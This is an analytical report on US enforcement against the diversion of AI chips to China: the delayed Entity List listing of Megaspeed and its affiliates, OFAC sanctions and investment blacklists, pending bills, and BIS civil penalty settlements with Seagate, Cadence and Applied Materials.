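Some critics suspect that Nvidia influenced Commerce. RedState reports that in August 2025 Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators after they had declined a meeting, and said that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had given the impression that they could talk. Citing The New York Times, it adds that the Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. The Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department.

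Commerce has never publicly explained the delay. Its joint statement with the Justice Department credits Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the investigation and doesn't mention the Entity List. Several explanations are possible:

- **Nvidia had already acted.** A listing may have seemed unnecessary once Megaspeed's main supplier had cut it off. The July 2025 order makes this a poor reason, because a listing that named Speedmatrix would have made it unlawful for Aivres to export to it without a license.
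- **A listing could have harmed the criminal case.** Investigators sometimes avoid alerting a suspect. Megaspeed, however, had known about the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive in June 2025.
- **The evidence was too weak.** This is possible, but the committee needs only a reasonable belief in a significant risk, and three of its member departments apparently thought the evidence was good enough.
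- **The administration wanted to protect the truce with China.** This fits the pause in all listings after October 2025, although it can't explain the months between June and October. The truce was still in force when BIS finally listed Megaspeed, so it evidently didn't rule out a listing.

The critics have the stronger argument. BIS could have listed Megaspeed and its subsidiaries in the summer of 2025, as it did in November 2026. It would have had to name each subsidiary, because listing Megaspeed alone would have covered Speedmatrix only during the six weeks when the Affiliates Rule applied. It is less clear how much difference an earlier listing would have made, because most of the known server orders may already have gone through by that summer.

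### The listing of 23 November 2026

Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List a few hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. The rule gives a single reason for all seven, the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. It identifies no chips, shipments or recipients, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. It also doesn't explain what had changed since June 2025.

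| Company | Country in the rule | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's owner |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary, with assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024 |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Reported to be a subsidiary; denies any shared ownership |
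| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Subsidiary |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |

A Commerce official said all the other companies had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). MSFusion had said a week earlier that it had no equity links with Megaspeed and that no outsider controlled it, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. The Straits Times calls MSFusion a subsidiary. If MSFusion is right, the Affiliates Rule would not have covered it even if the rule had been in force, and BIS had to name it to restrict it.

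Because the companies are named one by one, the listing also does not cover new majority-owned subsidiaries while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The November 2026 chip rule would still require a license to send them AI chips in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, but BIS would review each application case by case.

Megaspeed says it conducts lawful business and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025. It has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and make an inventory of its GPUs. If the firm can show each GPU's serial number and location, that will be useful evidence against the claim that the chips went to China, but it would not show who has been using them.

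Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains that US restrictions increasingly rest on presumed risks rather than proven violations. That is an accurate description of the Entity List. The low standard lets officials act before the chips are gone, but a company that has done nothing wrong can lose its suppliers and never learn why. The argument for acting early on risk is weaker when officials wait 17 months.

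The listing also doesn't take away the chips Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's response may affect those more, because its trade ministry said it would advise data centers there not to provide space or services to the seven companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Singapore is continuing its own investigation.

### Does the missing Footnote 4 matter?

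Schneider reports in *Jensen Returns* that McGuire noticed the omission of Footnote 4 while reading the rule aloud during a podcast recording. BIS had applied the footnote to Chinese companies it listed over access to advanced AI chips, but none of the seven new entries has it. McGuire wrote in an X post, reproduced in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), that the rule had left out the key provision and therefore "has ZERO effect". Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so on this view a seller outside the United States could still ship them to Megaspeed freely.

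BIS rejects this. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. A Commerce official added that existing rules already give BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad, Gulf News reports.

The listing requires a license for everything subject to the EAR. That includes an H100 made in Taiwan and sent to Megaspeed, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, section 734.9(h), now applies worldwide. A seller therefore needs a license to send Megaspeed an H100, and BIS will presume denial. On AI chips, BIS is right and McGuire is wrong to claim that the listing has no effect. Wackman's wording is slightly too strong, because a shipment with a license would be lawful.

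McGuire is right that the listing is narrower than it could have been. A data center also needs networking chips, memory, storage and ordinary processors, and may want weaker AI chips for some work. Foreign-made versions with few American parts can fall outside the EAR, so Megaspeed may be able to keep buying them. Many of these would have needed a license if the listing had included Footnote 4. Its absence matters more for keeping Megaspeed's existing data centers running than for adding new AI chips. BIS hasn't said whether it left out the footnote on purpose.

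The licensing policy is another weak point. Peter Harrell, an economic official in the Biden White House, warned on the same podcast that the President could direct BIS to grant licenses despite its new rules. A presumption of denial is only a policy, and Footnote 4 wouldn't have changed that.

### Does Apex belong on the list?

Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". BIS listed Apex for a risk rather than for past conduct, so the denial and the listing could both be right.

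BIS has published no facts about Apex, but Apex's financial agreements with Megaspeed are the most obvious source of concern. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. If Speedmatrix failed to provide the computing power that Apex had paid for, Apex could presumably claim the equipment. Because Apex has a Chinese parent, handing over the servers would require a license, as selling them to Apex would. But a creditor with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong reason to look for a way around the rule.

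The committee may have other information. Bloomberg has reported that US officials suspect Alibaba of being an end customer of a large smuggling operation that used a different intermediary. Alibaba categorically denies using smuggled chips.

Alibaba's defenders can point out that prepayment is normal, because companies like Megaspeed often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips, and that lenders commonly take equipment as security. Washington allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad for years, and Apex appears to have done so openly enough to register the security in company filings. If the objection is to large-scale renting, it should apply to other Chinese tenants too. Senator Maria Cantwell's letter to Lutnick on 15 November cited reports that both Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, but BIS did not add ByteDance to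 the list in the same rule.

The public evidence against Apex is weaker than the evidence against Megaspeed. The pledge is a plausible reason to see a risk and may be enough to meet the low standard, but the committee hasn't said it relied on the pledge.

The listing changes little for advanced chips, because sellers have needed a license to supply them to Apex since 2023. It matters more for ordinary American equipment and software, and perhaps for rentals. If a data center buys servers specifically for Apex to use, BIS could argue that Apex is the end user and that the listing covers the purchase, whatever the size of the rental.

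Alibaba says it will "seek all legal avenues". In late October 2026 a federal judge ruled in its favor over a different blacklist, the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military, and blocked certain restrictions, according to Global Times. The Entity List is harder to challenge, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which companies usually ask courts to review an agency's reasoning. Alibaba could still bring constitutional claims, or ask the committee to remove Apex, which would require a unanimous vote, including the Defense Department's.

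## Financial sanctions and investment blacklists

An Entity List entry restricts the goods a company may receive, so the seven companies that BIS listed in November 2026 could keep their bank accounts. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, freezes a company's money by adding the company to the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN List. OFAC has listed electronics suppliers to Russia and Iran, but searches up to 6 December 2026 found nobody listed for diverting AI chips to China.

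Two milder lists, one at Treasury and one at the Defense Department, include some of China's best-known AI companies. Neither freezes assets, though people often mistake them for sanctions.

### What an SDN listing does

According to *OFAC FAQ 91*, a listing blocks any property of the listed person that is in the United States or held by a US person, and US persons generally may not deal with that person. "US person" covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized in the United States, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

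Blocking freezes property. The listed person keeps title to it, according to OFAC, but can't withdraw, sell or transfer it without the agency's permission. In a forfeiture, by contrast, the government becomes the owner. Whoever holds blocked property must report it within 10 business days. No judge has to approve the freeze, and it can last for years.

The restrictions also cover any company in which blocked persons together own at least 50 percent, even if OFAC has never named it. BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule has the same ownership test.

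Foreign banks are not US persons, but their need for dollars gives them one reason to drop a listed customer. A bank in Kuala Lumpur usually makes dollar payments through a "correspondent account" that it holds at a bank in New York. If it sends a listed customer's payment through that account, it can cause the New York bank to break US law, and causing that violation is itself illegal.

The other reason is that under some sanctions programs Treasury can punish the foreign bank directly. In December 2023 President Biden gave Treasury the power to cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, and in the following months several Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia. A proposed amendment of June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require Treasury to bar or restrict correspondent accounts for foreign banks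 that knowingly provide significant services to people sanctioned over Russia.

### One broker on either list

Suppose a broker in Malaysia buys H100 servers and sends them on to Shenzhen. The broker has $2 million in a New York account and expects a $7.6 million payment from China, about the price of the 27 servers in the Earthmade indictment.

| What the broker tries to do | On the Entity List | On the SDN List |
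|---|---|---|
| Receive the $7.6 million in dollars | The listing doesn't stop it, though a bank that knowingly finances an illegal export breaks the law | The New York bank that handles the payment must freeze it |
| Use the $2 million in New York | No effect | The bank must freeze it |
| Hire an accountant in Los Angeles | No effect | Unlawful without OFAC's permission |
| Trade through a company that the broker half owns | Not covered while the Affiliates Rule is suspended | Covered automatically |
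| Buy an H100 server in Singapore with Malaysian ringgit | The seller needs a license, which BIS will probably refuse | The listing by itself may not reach a sale with no American person or bank involved |

The frozen payment would hurt the customer as well as the broker, because the American bank can't simply send the money back to Shenzhen.

The last row shows why an SDN listing can't replace an Entity List entry. BIS has partly addressed this by applying license requirements to some people on the SDN List, including certain Russia-linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. If the government created a sanctions program for chip smugglers, BIS would probably have to extend those requirements to the people sanctioned under it or add them to the Entity List.

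### Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies

OFAC also keeps the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* explains that US persons may not buy or sell listed companies' publicly traded securities, but that the list doesn't block the companies' property. An American pension fund can't buy a listed company's shares in Hong Kong, for example, but an American bank can still process the company's payments, and this list doesn't prevent anyone from selling the company a server.

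The U.S. investment blacklist of Chinese companies goes back to a 1999 defense act that let the President use emergency economic powers against "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, according to DLA Piper (2026). President Trump used that law for an investment ban in 2020. In 2021 President Biden put Treasury in charge of the blacklist and extended it to surveillance technology.

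SenseTime, a Hong Kong AI company known for facial recognition, is the clearest AI example. OFAC listed it on 10 December 2021, just before its planned initial public offering. Treasury said the company had developed software that could identify a person's ethnicity, with a focus on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. SenseTime denied the accusation and postponed the offering. It then excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million by the end of the month, close to its original target, evidently because investors from China and Hong Kong had enough money to replace them.

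Treasury may soon have to explain why other AI companies are missing from its list. The COINS Act, part of the 2026 defense act, requires the President to report to Congress every two years on whether any company on the Pentagon's section 1260H list qualifies for Treasury's list, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The Pentagon's list now includes Alibaba and Baidu. California Insider's *Bill Aims to Keep US Investors Away From Blacklisted CCP Officials* reports that Representative Elise Stefanik and Senator Rick Scott want to go further with a bill that they say would stop Treasury from delaying action against companies the government has already identified as threats.

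### The Pentagon's section 1260H list

Section 1260H of the 2021 defense act requires the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" at least once a year until the end of 2030. To be listed, a company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and engage in commercial activity such as manufacturing or exporting, according to the department's notice of 10 June 2026. The definition covers companies with ties to the Chinese military and those that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces.

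In the June update, the department added 65 names and removed 10 after finding that they did not operate in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) lists Alibaba, Baidu, the robot maker Unitree and the optical component maker Innolight among the additions. The list now has 188 names, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*.

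The listing mainly affects government purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies, and a year later it will also be barred from buying their products through third parties. Few Chinese AI companies sell to the Pentagon, so the indirect effects probably matter more. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that a listed company is at higher risk of being added to Treasury's investment list. BIS may also treat it as a military end user, which can cut it off from American semiconductors.

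The Pentagon may not contract with a company whose lobbyists also represent a company on its list of Chinese military companies. On 26 October 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from enforcing this rule over Alibaba's lobbyists, in a decision about free speech. Alibaba remains on the list and is suing to be removed, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. According to The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW's CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026), the order protects only Alibaba, so the rule still applies to a contractor that shares a lobbyist with Baidu.

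Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list over alleged military ties, which it denies, and its subsidiary Apex is on the Entity List. OFAC has not frozen the assets of either company.

### Sanctions on suppliers to Russia and Iran

OFAC has used the SDN List against chip suppliers for years, mostly when the chips were going into weapons. In March 2022, a month after the invasion of Ukraine, it listed Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker. In September it listed Sinno Electronics, a Chinese distributor that had supplied a procurement company working for the Russian military. BIS had already put Sinno on the Entity List in June, so the company lost access first to American goods and then to the American financial system.

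In April 2023 OFAC sanctioned several electronics distributors in Hong Kong and mainland China, and a company in Malaysia, for supplying a front company that bought parts for Iran's drones and military. The traders were small, and some worked in the same places as the middlemen in the AI-chip cases, but they sold ordinary electronic components that cost a tiny fraction of the price of an H100.

Iran has since become OFAC's main target, accounting for about half of the agency's listings in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *International Trade 2025 Year-End Update*. In 2026 the Treasury sanctioned ten people and companies in the Middle East, Asia and Eastern Europe for helping Iran's military obtain weapons and materials for drones and missiles. It announced nine more in *Economic Fury Disrupts Foreign Networks Supporting Iran’s Military and Weapons Programs*.

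These listings have not stopped the trade. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *S.2657 Managers Substitute Amendment* includes findings that the United States has sanctioned a wide range of suppliers in China for sending Russia machine tools, radar components and other equipment, and that people and companies in China continue to evade the sanctions. The listings may still have made the goods slower and more expensive to get, but the continued evasion is a reason not to expect too much from them in the chip trade.

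### Why nobody is on the SDN List for AI chips

An SDN listing of Megaspeed, or of a company named in one of the prosecutions, would almost certainly have made headlines. But the press could have missed the listing of a minor broker, or of an AI chip trader whom OFAC sanctioned for another reason.

The main obstacle to sanctioning chip smugglers is probably legal. OFAC lists people under sanctions programs, and a statute or executive order defines who qualifies for each program. The Russia and Iran programs cover people who help arm those countries. No existing program appears to include smuggling commercial AI chips to China as a ground for listing. OFAC could perhaps use a broader program if it linked the chips to weapons development. The President could also create a new program by executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, without new legislation.

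Asked on 13 November whether Congress should act on export controls, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied, "We have all the authorities that we need," The Straits Times reported. He was criticizing Commerce over Megaspeed, but his own department, which runs the SDN List, had not listed Megaspeed either.

### Bills in Congress

No known bill would require financial sanctions on chip smugglers. The closest is the Economic Espionage Prevention Act, whose text the U.S. House of Representatives has approved. It would let the President freeze the assets of a "foreign adversary entity" that knowingly violates US export control laws, steals trade secrets or gives material support to an adversary's military. It would also allow visa bans.

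The bill has three limits. The President "may" impose the sanctions but does not have to. The target must act "knowingly", while BIS can put a company on the Entity List merely because it poses a risk. A "foreign adversary entity" must have some tie to a country such as China or Russia, so a Malaysian broker with no Chinese owner would probably not qualify.

The House passed the bill on 5 May 2025, but the Senate had not acted on it by June 2026, according to CongressDocket. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Legislative Update*, but it died in the Senate.

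Lawmakers have made more progress on sanctions for copying AI models. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would authorize sanctions on foreign companies that extract an American model's answers on a large scale and use them to build a competing model, a practice called distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, also recommends considering sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property. Financial sanctions suit this problem better than export licenses do, because a company can copy a model over the internet without receiving any shipment.

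Congress has preferred export controls for chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three measures to the annual defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

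### Should Treasury sanction chip smugglers?

Sanctions have an obvious advantage in speed. OFAC lists people on its own determination (OFAC, 2026), without a committee vote. By comparison, Commerce took 17 months to list Megaspeed after inspecting it, and prosecutors took about 32 months to indict Lui.

Sanctions can also reach people whom prosecutors can't. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Hong Kong company called Fortune Global wired Hsu $1.5 million, and prosecutors would struggle to bring its managers to Texas for trial. If the company had been on the SDN List, the first American bank to handle the wire would have had to freeze it. But OFAC would have needed to know about Fortune Global beforehand, and nothing public shows that any agency did. A smuggler who fears being listed can also set up another company or ask to be paid in yuan, although American dealers will usually want dollars.

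The main argument against sanctions is that China might retaliate. Fear of a trade dispute reportedly held up even the milder measure against Megaspeed. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* cites an Axios report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted listing the company because it could increase tensions with Beijing. The Commerce Department denied a conversation between Lutnick and Bessent that Axios also described. In February 2026 the Pentagon withdrew its updated 1260H list about an hour after it appeared, which Reuters' *US Withdraws List of Chinese Firms Linked to Military* (2026) interpreted as an effort to protect the trade truce. China could also bring back the rare earth export controls it suspended under that truce.

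This argument is much stronger for some targets than for others. The Pentagon published its list in June, less than a month after President Trump visited Beijing. China's foreign ministry said that the United States had "unreasonably suppressed" Chinese companies, according to Dawn's *Pentagon accuses BYD, Baidu, Alibaba of aiding China’s military* (2026), but the truce survived. Freezing Alibaba's assets would be far more provocative than putting it on that list, but China would have little reason to start a trade war over sanctions on an obscure broker in Penang.

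Sanctions on large companies can also harm third parties. In April 2018 OFAC listed the Russian company Rusal, one of the world's biggest aluminum producers, because of its owner, Oleg Deripaska. Aluminum prices rose by more than a quarter within two weeks, and European manufacturers worried about their supplies. OFAC repeatedly postponed the deadlines for cutting ties with Rusal and removed it from the list in January 2019, after Deripaska gave up control. Listing Alibaba would trap American shareholders in their investments and force foreign banks to choose between one of Asia's largest companies and their access to dollars. Allied governments might also object to the listing of a company in their territory. Singapore's police have said that the country doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

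The low standard of proof is a problem even for small targets. OFAC holds no hearing beforehand and can rely on classified evidence, and judges give it considerable deference. Government blacklists sometimes contain mistakes. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under the 1999 law, finding that it rested on thin evidence, including an award to the company's founder. The Pentagon removed the company two months later. Xiaomi could afford to sue while its business continued. MSFusion, the Malaysian company that denies belonging to Megaspeed's group, can still pay its staff and lawyers while it contests its place on the Entity List. If it had been put on the SDN List instead, it might have lost its bank before it could contest the listing.

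## Civil penalties and settlements with companies

Most companies that BIS catches breaking the export rules negotiate a fine, because paying one lets them keep their bank accounts, suppliers and customers. The most important recent settlements are with Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials. All three had supplied Chinese organizations on the Entity List, but none had sold AI chips.

### How BIS sets the amount

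For each violation, BIS can charge a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was $364,992 in 2024, according to BIS's penalty guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, and an inflation adjustment raised it to $374,474 in 2025. In September 2025, Hallewell Ventures agreed to pay that amount for sending a private jet from the Maldives to Russia.

Below that ceiling, the starting figure, or "base penalty", depends on whether the company reported itself and whether the case is "egregious". The director of the Office of Export Enforcement decides whether a case is egregious, mainly by considering how deliberate the conduct was, what managers knew and how much it harmed national security.

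Suppose a dealer sends ten shipments of servers to China without a license, each worth $1 million. Twice the value of a shipment is $2 million, well above the fixed sum, so the maximum is $20 million for all ten. The base penalties are:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer reported the violations first | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| BIS found out some other way | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

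The fixed sum matters when shipments are small. If each of the ten shipments were worth $10,000, the maximum would be 10 × $374,474, or about $3.7 million, for $100,000 of goods. In January 2025, the machine-tool maker Haas Automation agreed to pay $1.5 million, about 51 times the value of the $29,254 in parts that had reached listed companies in Russia and China. But BIS can impose a penalty far below the value of the goods. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries sent $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company and paid $500,000, or about 3 percent of their value.

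BIS then adjusts the base penalty. It raises the penalty for concealment, ignored warnings and the involvement of senior managers. It lowers the penalty for fixing the problem, for giving investigators unusual help, and for evidence that BIS would probably have granted a license. A seller that sent H200s to China without a license in late 2024 couldn't have used that last argument, because BIS presumed it would refuse such applications. A seller that did the same in mid-2026 might try it, because BIS had begun to approve such sales by then.

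Most cases end without a fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that in fiscal year 2025 it sent 455 warning letters and agreed on civil penalties with ten companies for export violations. BIS can also settle without any payment, as it did with M&M Wireless, which had undervalued its exports in official filings. The company accepted compliance training and a suspended denial order, which takes effect only if the company breaks the settlement terms.

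Companies have good reasons to settle early. BIS usually charges one violation per transaction in a settlement but reserves the right to bring every available charge if the company fights the case. A company that settles gives up its right to a hearing and to challenge the result in court.

### Reporting a violation voluntarily

A voluntary self-disclosure, which a company must make to BIS on its own initiative, halves the top of the base penalty range. Since September 2024, the guidelines have also treated a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

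Companies whose past sales to data centers needed a license under BIS's current reading of its 2023 rule now face this choice. Suppose such a company made $100 million in these sales and expects BIS to charge the top of the base range. Reporting the sales costs $50 million in an ordinary case. Keeping quiet costs nothing if BIS never finds out, $100 million if it does and considers the case ordinary, and $200 million if it considers the case egregious. On these numbers alone, keeping quiet is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below one in two, or below one in four if BIS would then consider the case egregious.

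In practice the incentive to report is stronger, because BIS says good-faith mistakes often end with a warning letter or no action. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* quotes Matthew Axelrod, the Biden administration's head of export enforcement, as saying significant disclosures rose by nearly 70 percent in the 18 months after BIS changed its policy.

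In January 2026, BIS fined Exyte Management, a German engineering company, $1.5 million even though Exyte had disclosed that its Chinese subsidiary transferred goods to a listed Beijing chip factory. The fine may discourage other companies from disclosing violations. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, warns that if BIS punishes disclosures more aggressively, companies may deal with violations internally.

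### Seagate's disk drives for Huawei

In August 2020 BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to cover more foreign-made goods going to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips. Only three companies could make the hard disk drives that Huawei needed. Two announced that they had stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate, an American company, kept selling.

Over the next 13 months, Seagate supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives worth $1,104,732,205, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*. Seagate also signed a three-year cooperation agreement with Huawei and extended it more than $1 billion in temporary credit. At one point, Seagate redirected drives from an American customer to supply China.

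Seagate had misread the rule as applying only to the last stage of manufacturing. The rule covered every stage, and Seagate's factories used American-designed equipment to make and inspect parts. In January 2021 an equipment supplier sent Seagate a notice explaining the restriction, but Seagate kept shipping for another eight months.

In April 2023 Seagate admitted the conduct, which BIS counted as 429 violations, and agreed to pay $300 million in 20 quarterly installments ending in July 2028. It also accepted three audits and a suspended five-year denial order. The penalty is 27 percent of the value of the drives:

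300,000,000 ÷ 1,104,732,205 ≈ 0.27

The statutory maximum would have been at least $2.2 billion. BIS didn't explain why the penalty was lower, but the maximum might have threatened the company's survival.

BIS (2023) said the penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales. A penalty of twice the profit makes a violation unprofitable on average only if the chance of being caught is above one in two. Seagate ran a much higher risk than that because it sold openly to the best-known company on the Entity List, but a company that hid its sales might not.

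### Cadence's software for a military university

Cadence Design Systems, based in San Jose, sells the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. Its customers included China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's military leadership. BIS listed the university in February 2015 because it had used American components in supercomputers that US officials believed could simulate nuclear explosions.

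Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day, but employees continued to supply the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Cadence ended the relationship in September 2020. It then let the customer assign its contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the university, and kept supplying Phytium until February 2021.

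Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and agreed to pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and $95.3 million to BIS. The U.S. Department of Justice and BIS each credited part of what the company paid the other, which reduced the total to just over $140 million, according to the department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Cadence had not voluntarily reported the violations, and it got only partial credit for cooperation because it did not hand over relevant messages or arrange interviews with certain employees in China on its own initiative. BIS also required two internal audits, and the court imposed three years of probation.

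The goods were worth $45.3 million. The BIS penalty was 2.1 times that value, and the total that Cadence had to pay was about 3.1 times. The BIS penalty could exceed twice the value of the goods because the maximum penalty for small transactions is a fixed sum rather than twice their value.

### Applied Materials and the Korean detour

Applied Materials, a California company, makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The company sold them to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker. On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a license to supply SMIC with such equipment, and in December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List.

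Applied Materials had been building the machines in Massachusetts and shipping them directly to China. It now partly built them in Massachusetts, then shipped them with the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing before sending them to SMIC. Managers had discussed this "dual-build" plan since the spring. The day after BIS's letter, one manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. The company was also applying for licenses, but feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors before BIS decided.

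The company's trade compliance staff had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products. Customs law uses that test, but the export rules don't. BIS considered the machines American because production began in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there. The compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode it when a machine met their checklist.

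In February 2026 Applied Materials admitted 56 violations, two of them attempts, involving equipment worth $126,250,150. It agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice that value and the most the law allowed. The settlement also includes two internal audits and a suspended three-year denial order. The Justice Department brought no criminal charges, although the company had received grand jury subpoenas, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

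| Company | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty ÷ value | Admission | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1,104.7 million | $300 million | 0.27 | Admitted the conduct | Three audits, suspended five-year denial order |
| Cadence (2025) | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 | Pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case | Two audits, probation |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | Admitted the conduct | Two audits, suspended three-year denial order |

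Seagate and Applied Materials both misread a rule, but Applied Materials paid more than seven times as much relative to the value of the goods. BIS can argue that Applied Materials deserved the larger penalty because it had received a warning letter from BIS and reorganized production to keep serving one restricted customer. But Seagate's supplier had warned it too, and Seagate's sales were almost nine times as large. A change in policy probably explains much of the difference. In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase" in enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect Dramatic Increase in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). Most settlements are still well below the maximum penalty, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

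BIS lists only two grounds for activating the suspended denial orders against Seagate and Applied Materials: failing to pay on time and failing to complete the audits. A company that pays on time and completes the audits can therefore be fairly confident of avoiding the ban. ZTE's suspended order was stricter, because BIS could also activate it over a new violation or a false answer.

### TSMC and the sellers of AI chips

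Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, could face a larger penalty than any of these. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die, the bare piece of silicon inside a chip, in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The dies appear to have come through the chip designer Sophgo, which denies doing business with Huawei. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025.

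Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and that the penalty could be $1 billion or more. A $1 billion penalty at twice the transaction value would mean at least $500 million of unlicensed sales. BIS wouldn't need to prove that TSMC knew where the dies were going, because civil liability is strict. TSMC's knowledge would still affect the amount, since a manufacturer deceived by its customer has a good argument that its case isn't egregious.

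BIS had announced no penalty against TSMC by the spring of 2026. The bureau's annual report covers events up to March 2026 and ranks the Applied Materials penalty as its second-largest "stand-alone" one, behind Seagate's, so BIS can't have reached a billion-dollar settlement with TSMC by then. The joint statement of November 2026 on chip smuggling doesn't mention TSMC.

The large civil cases that BIS publicized in the same period also include no seller of AI chips or servers. Almost all of the penalties over chip exports to China in early 2026 involved SMIC, according to Kharon, a research firm. This is partly because BIS settlements come long after the sales. BIS announced its settlement with Seagate 19 months after the last illegal sale, with Applied Materials after 43 months, and with Cadence after 53. The server shipments that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case peaked in the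 spring of 2025. At the same pace, any civil penalty over them would come between December 2026 and late 2029, and BIS may prefer to wait for the criminal trial.

### The eighteen-fold rise in penalties

In that November statement, the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department said that monetary penalties had reached "new highs", an "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration". The figure comes from BIS's annual report, where the bureau compares about $324 million in 2025 with about $16 million in 2024. Those rounded numbers give a ratio of about 20.

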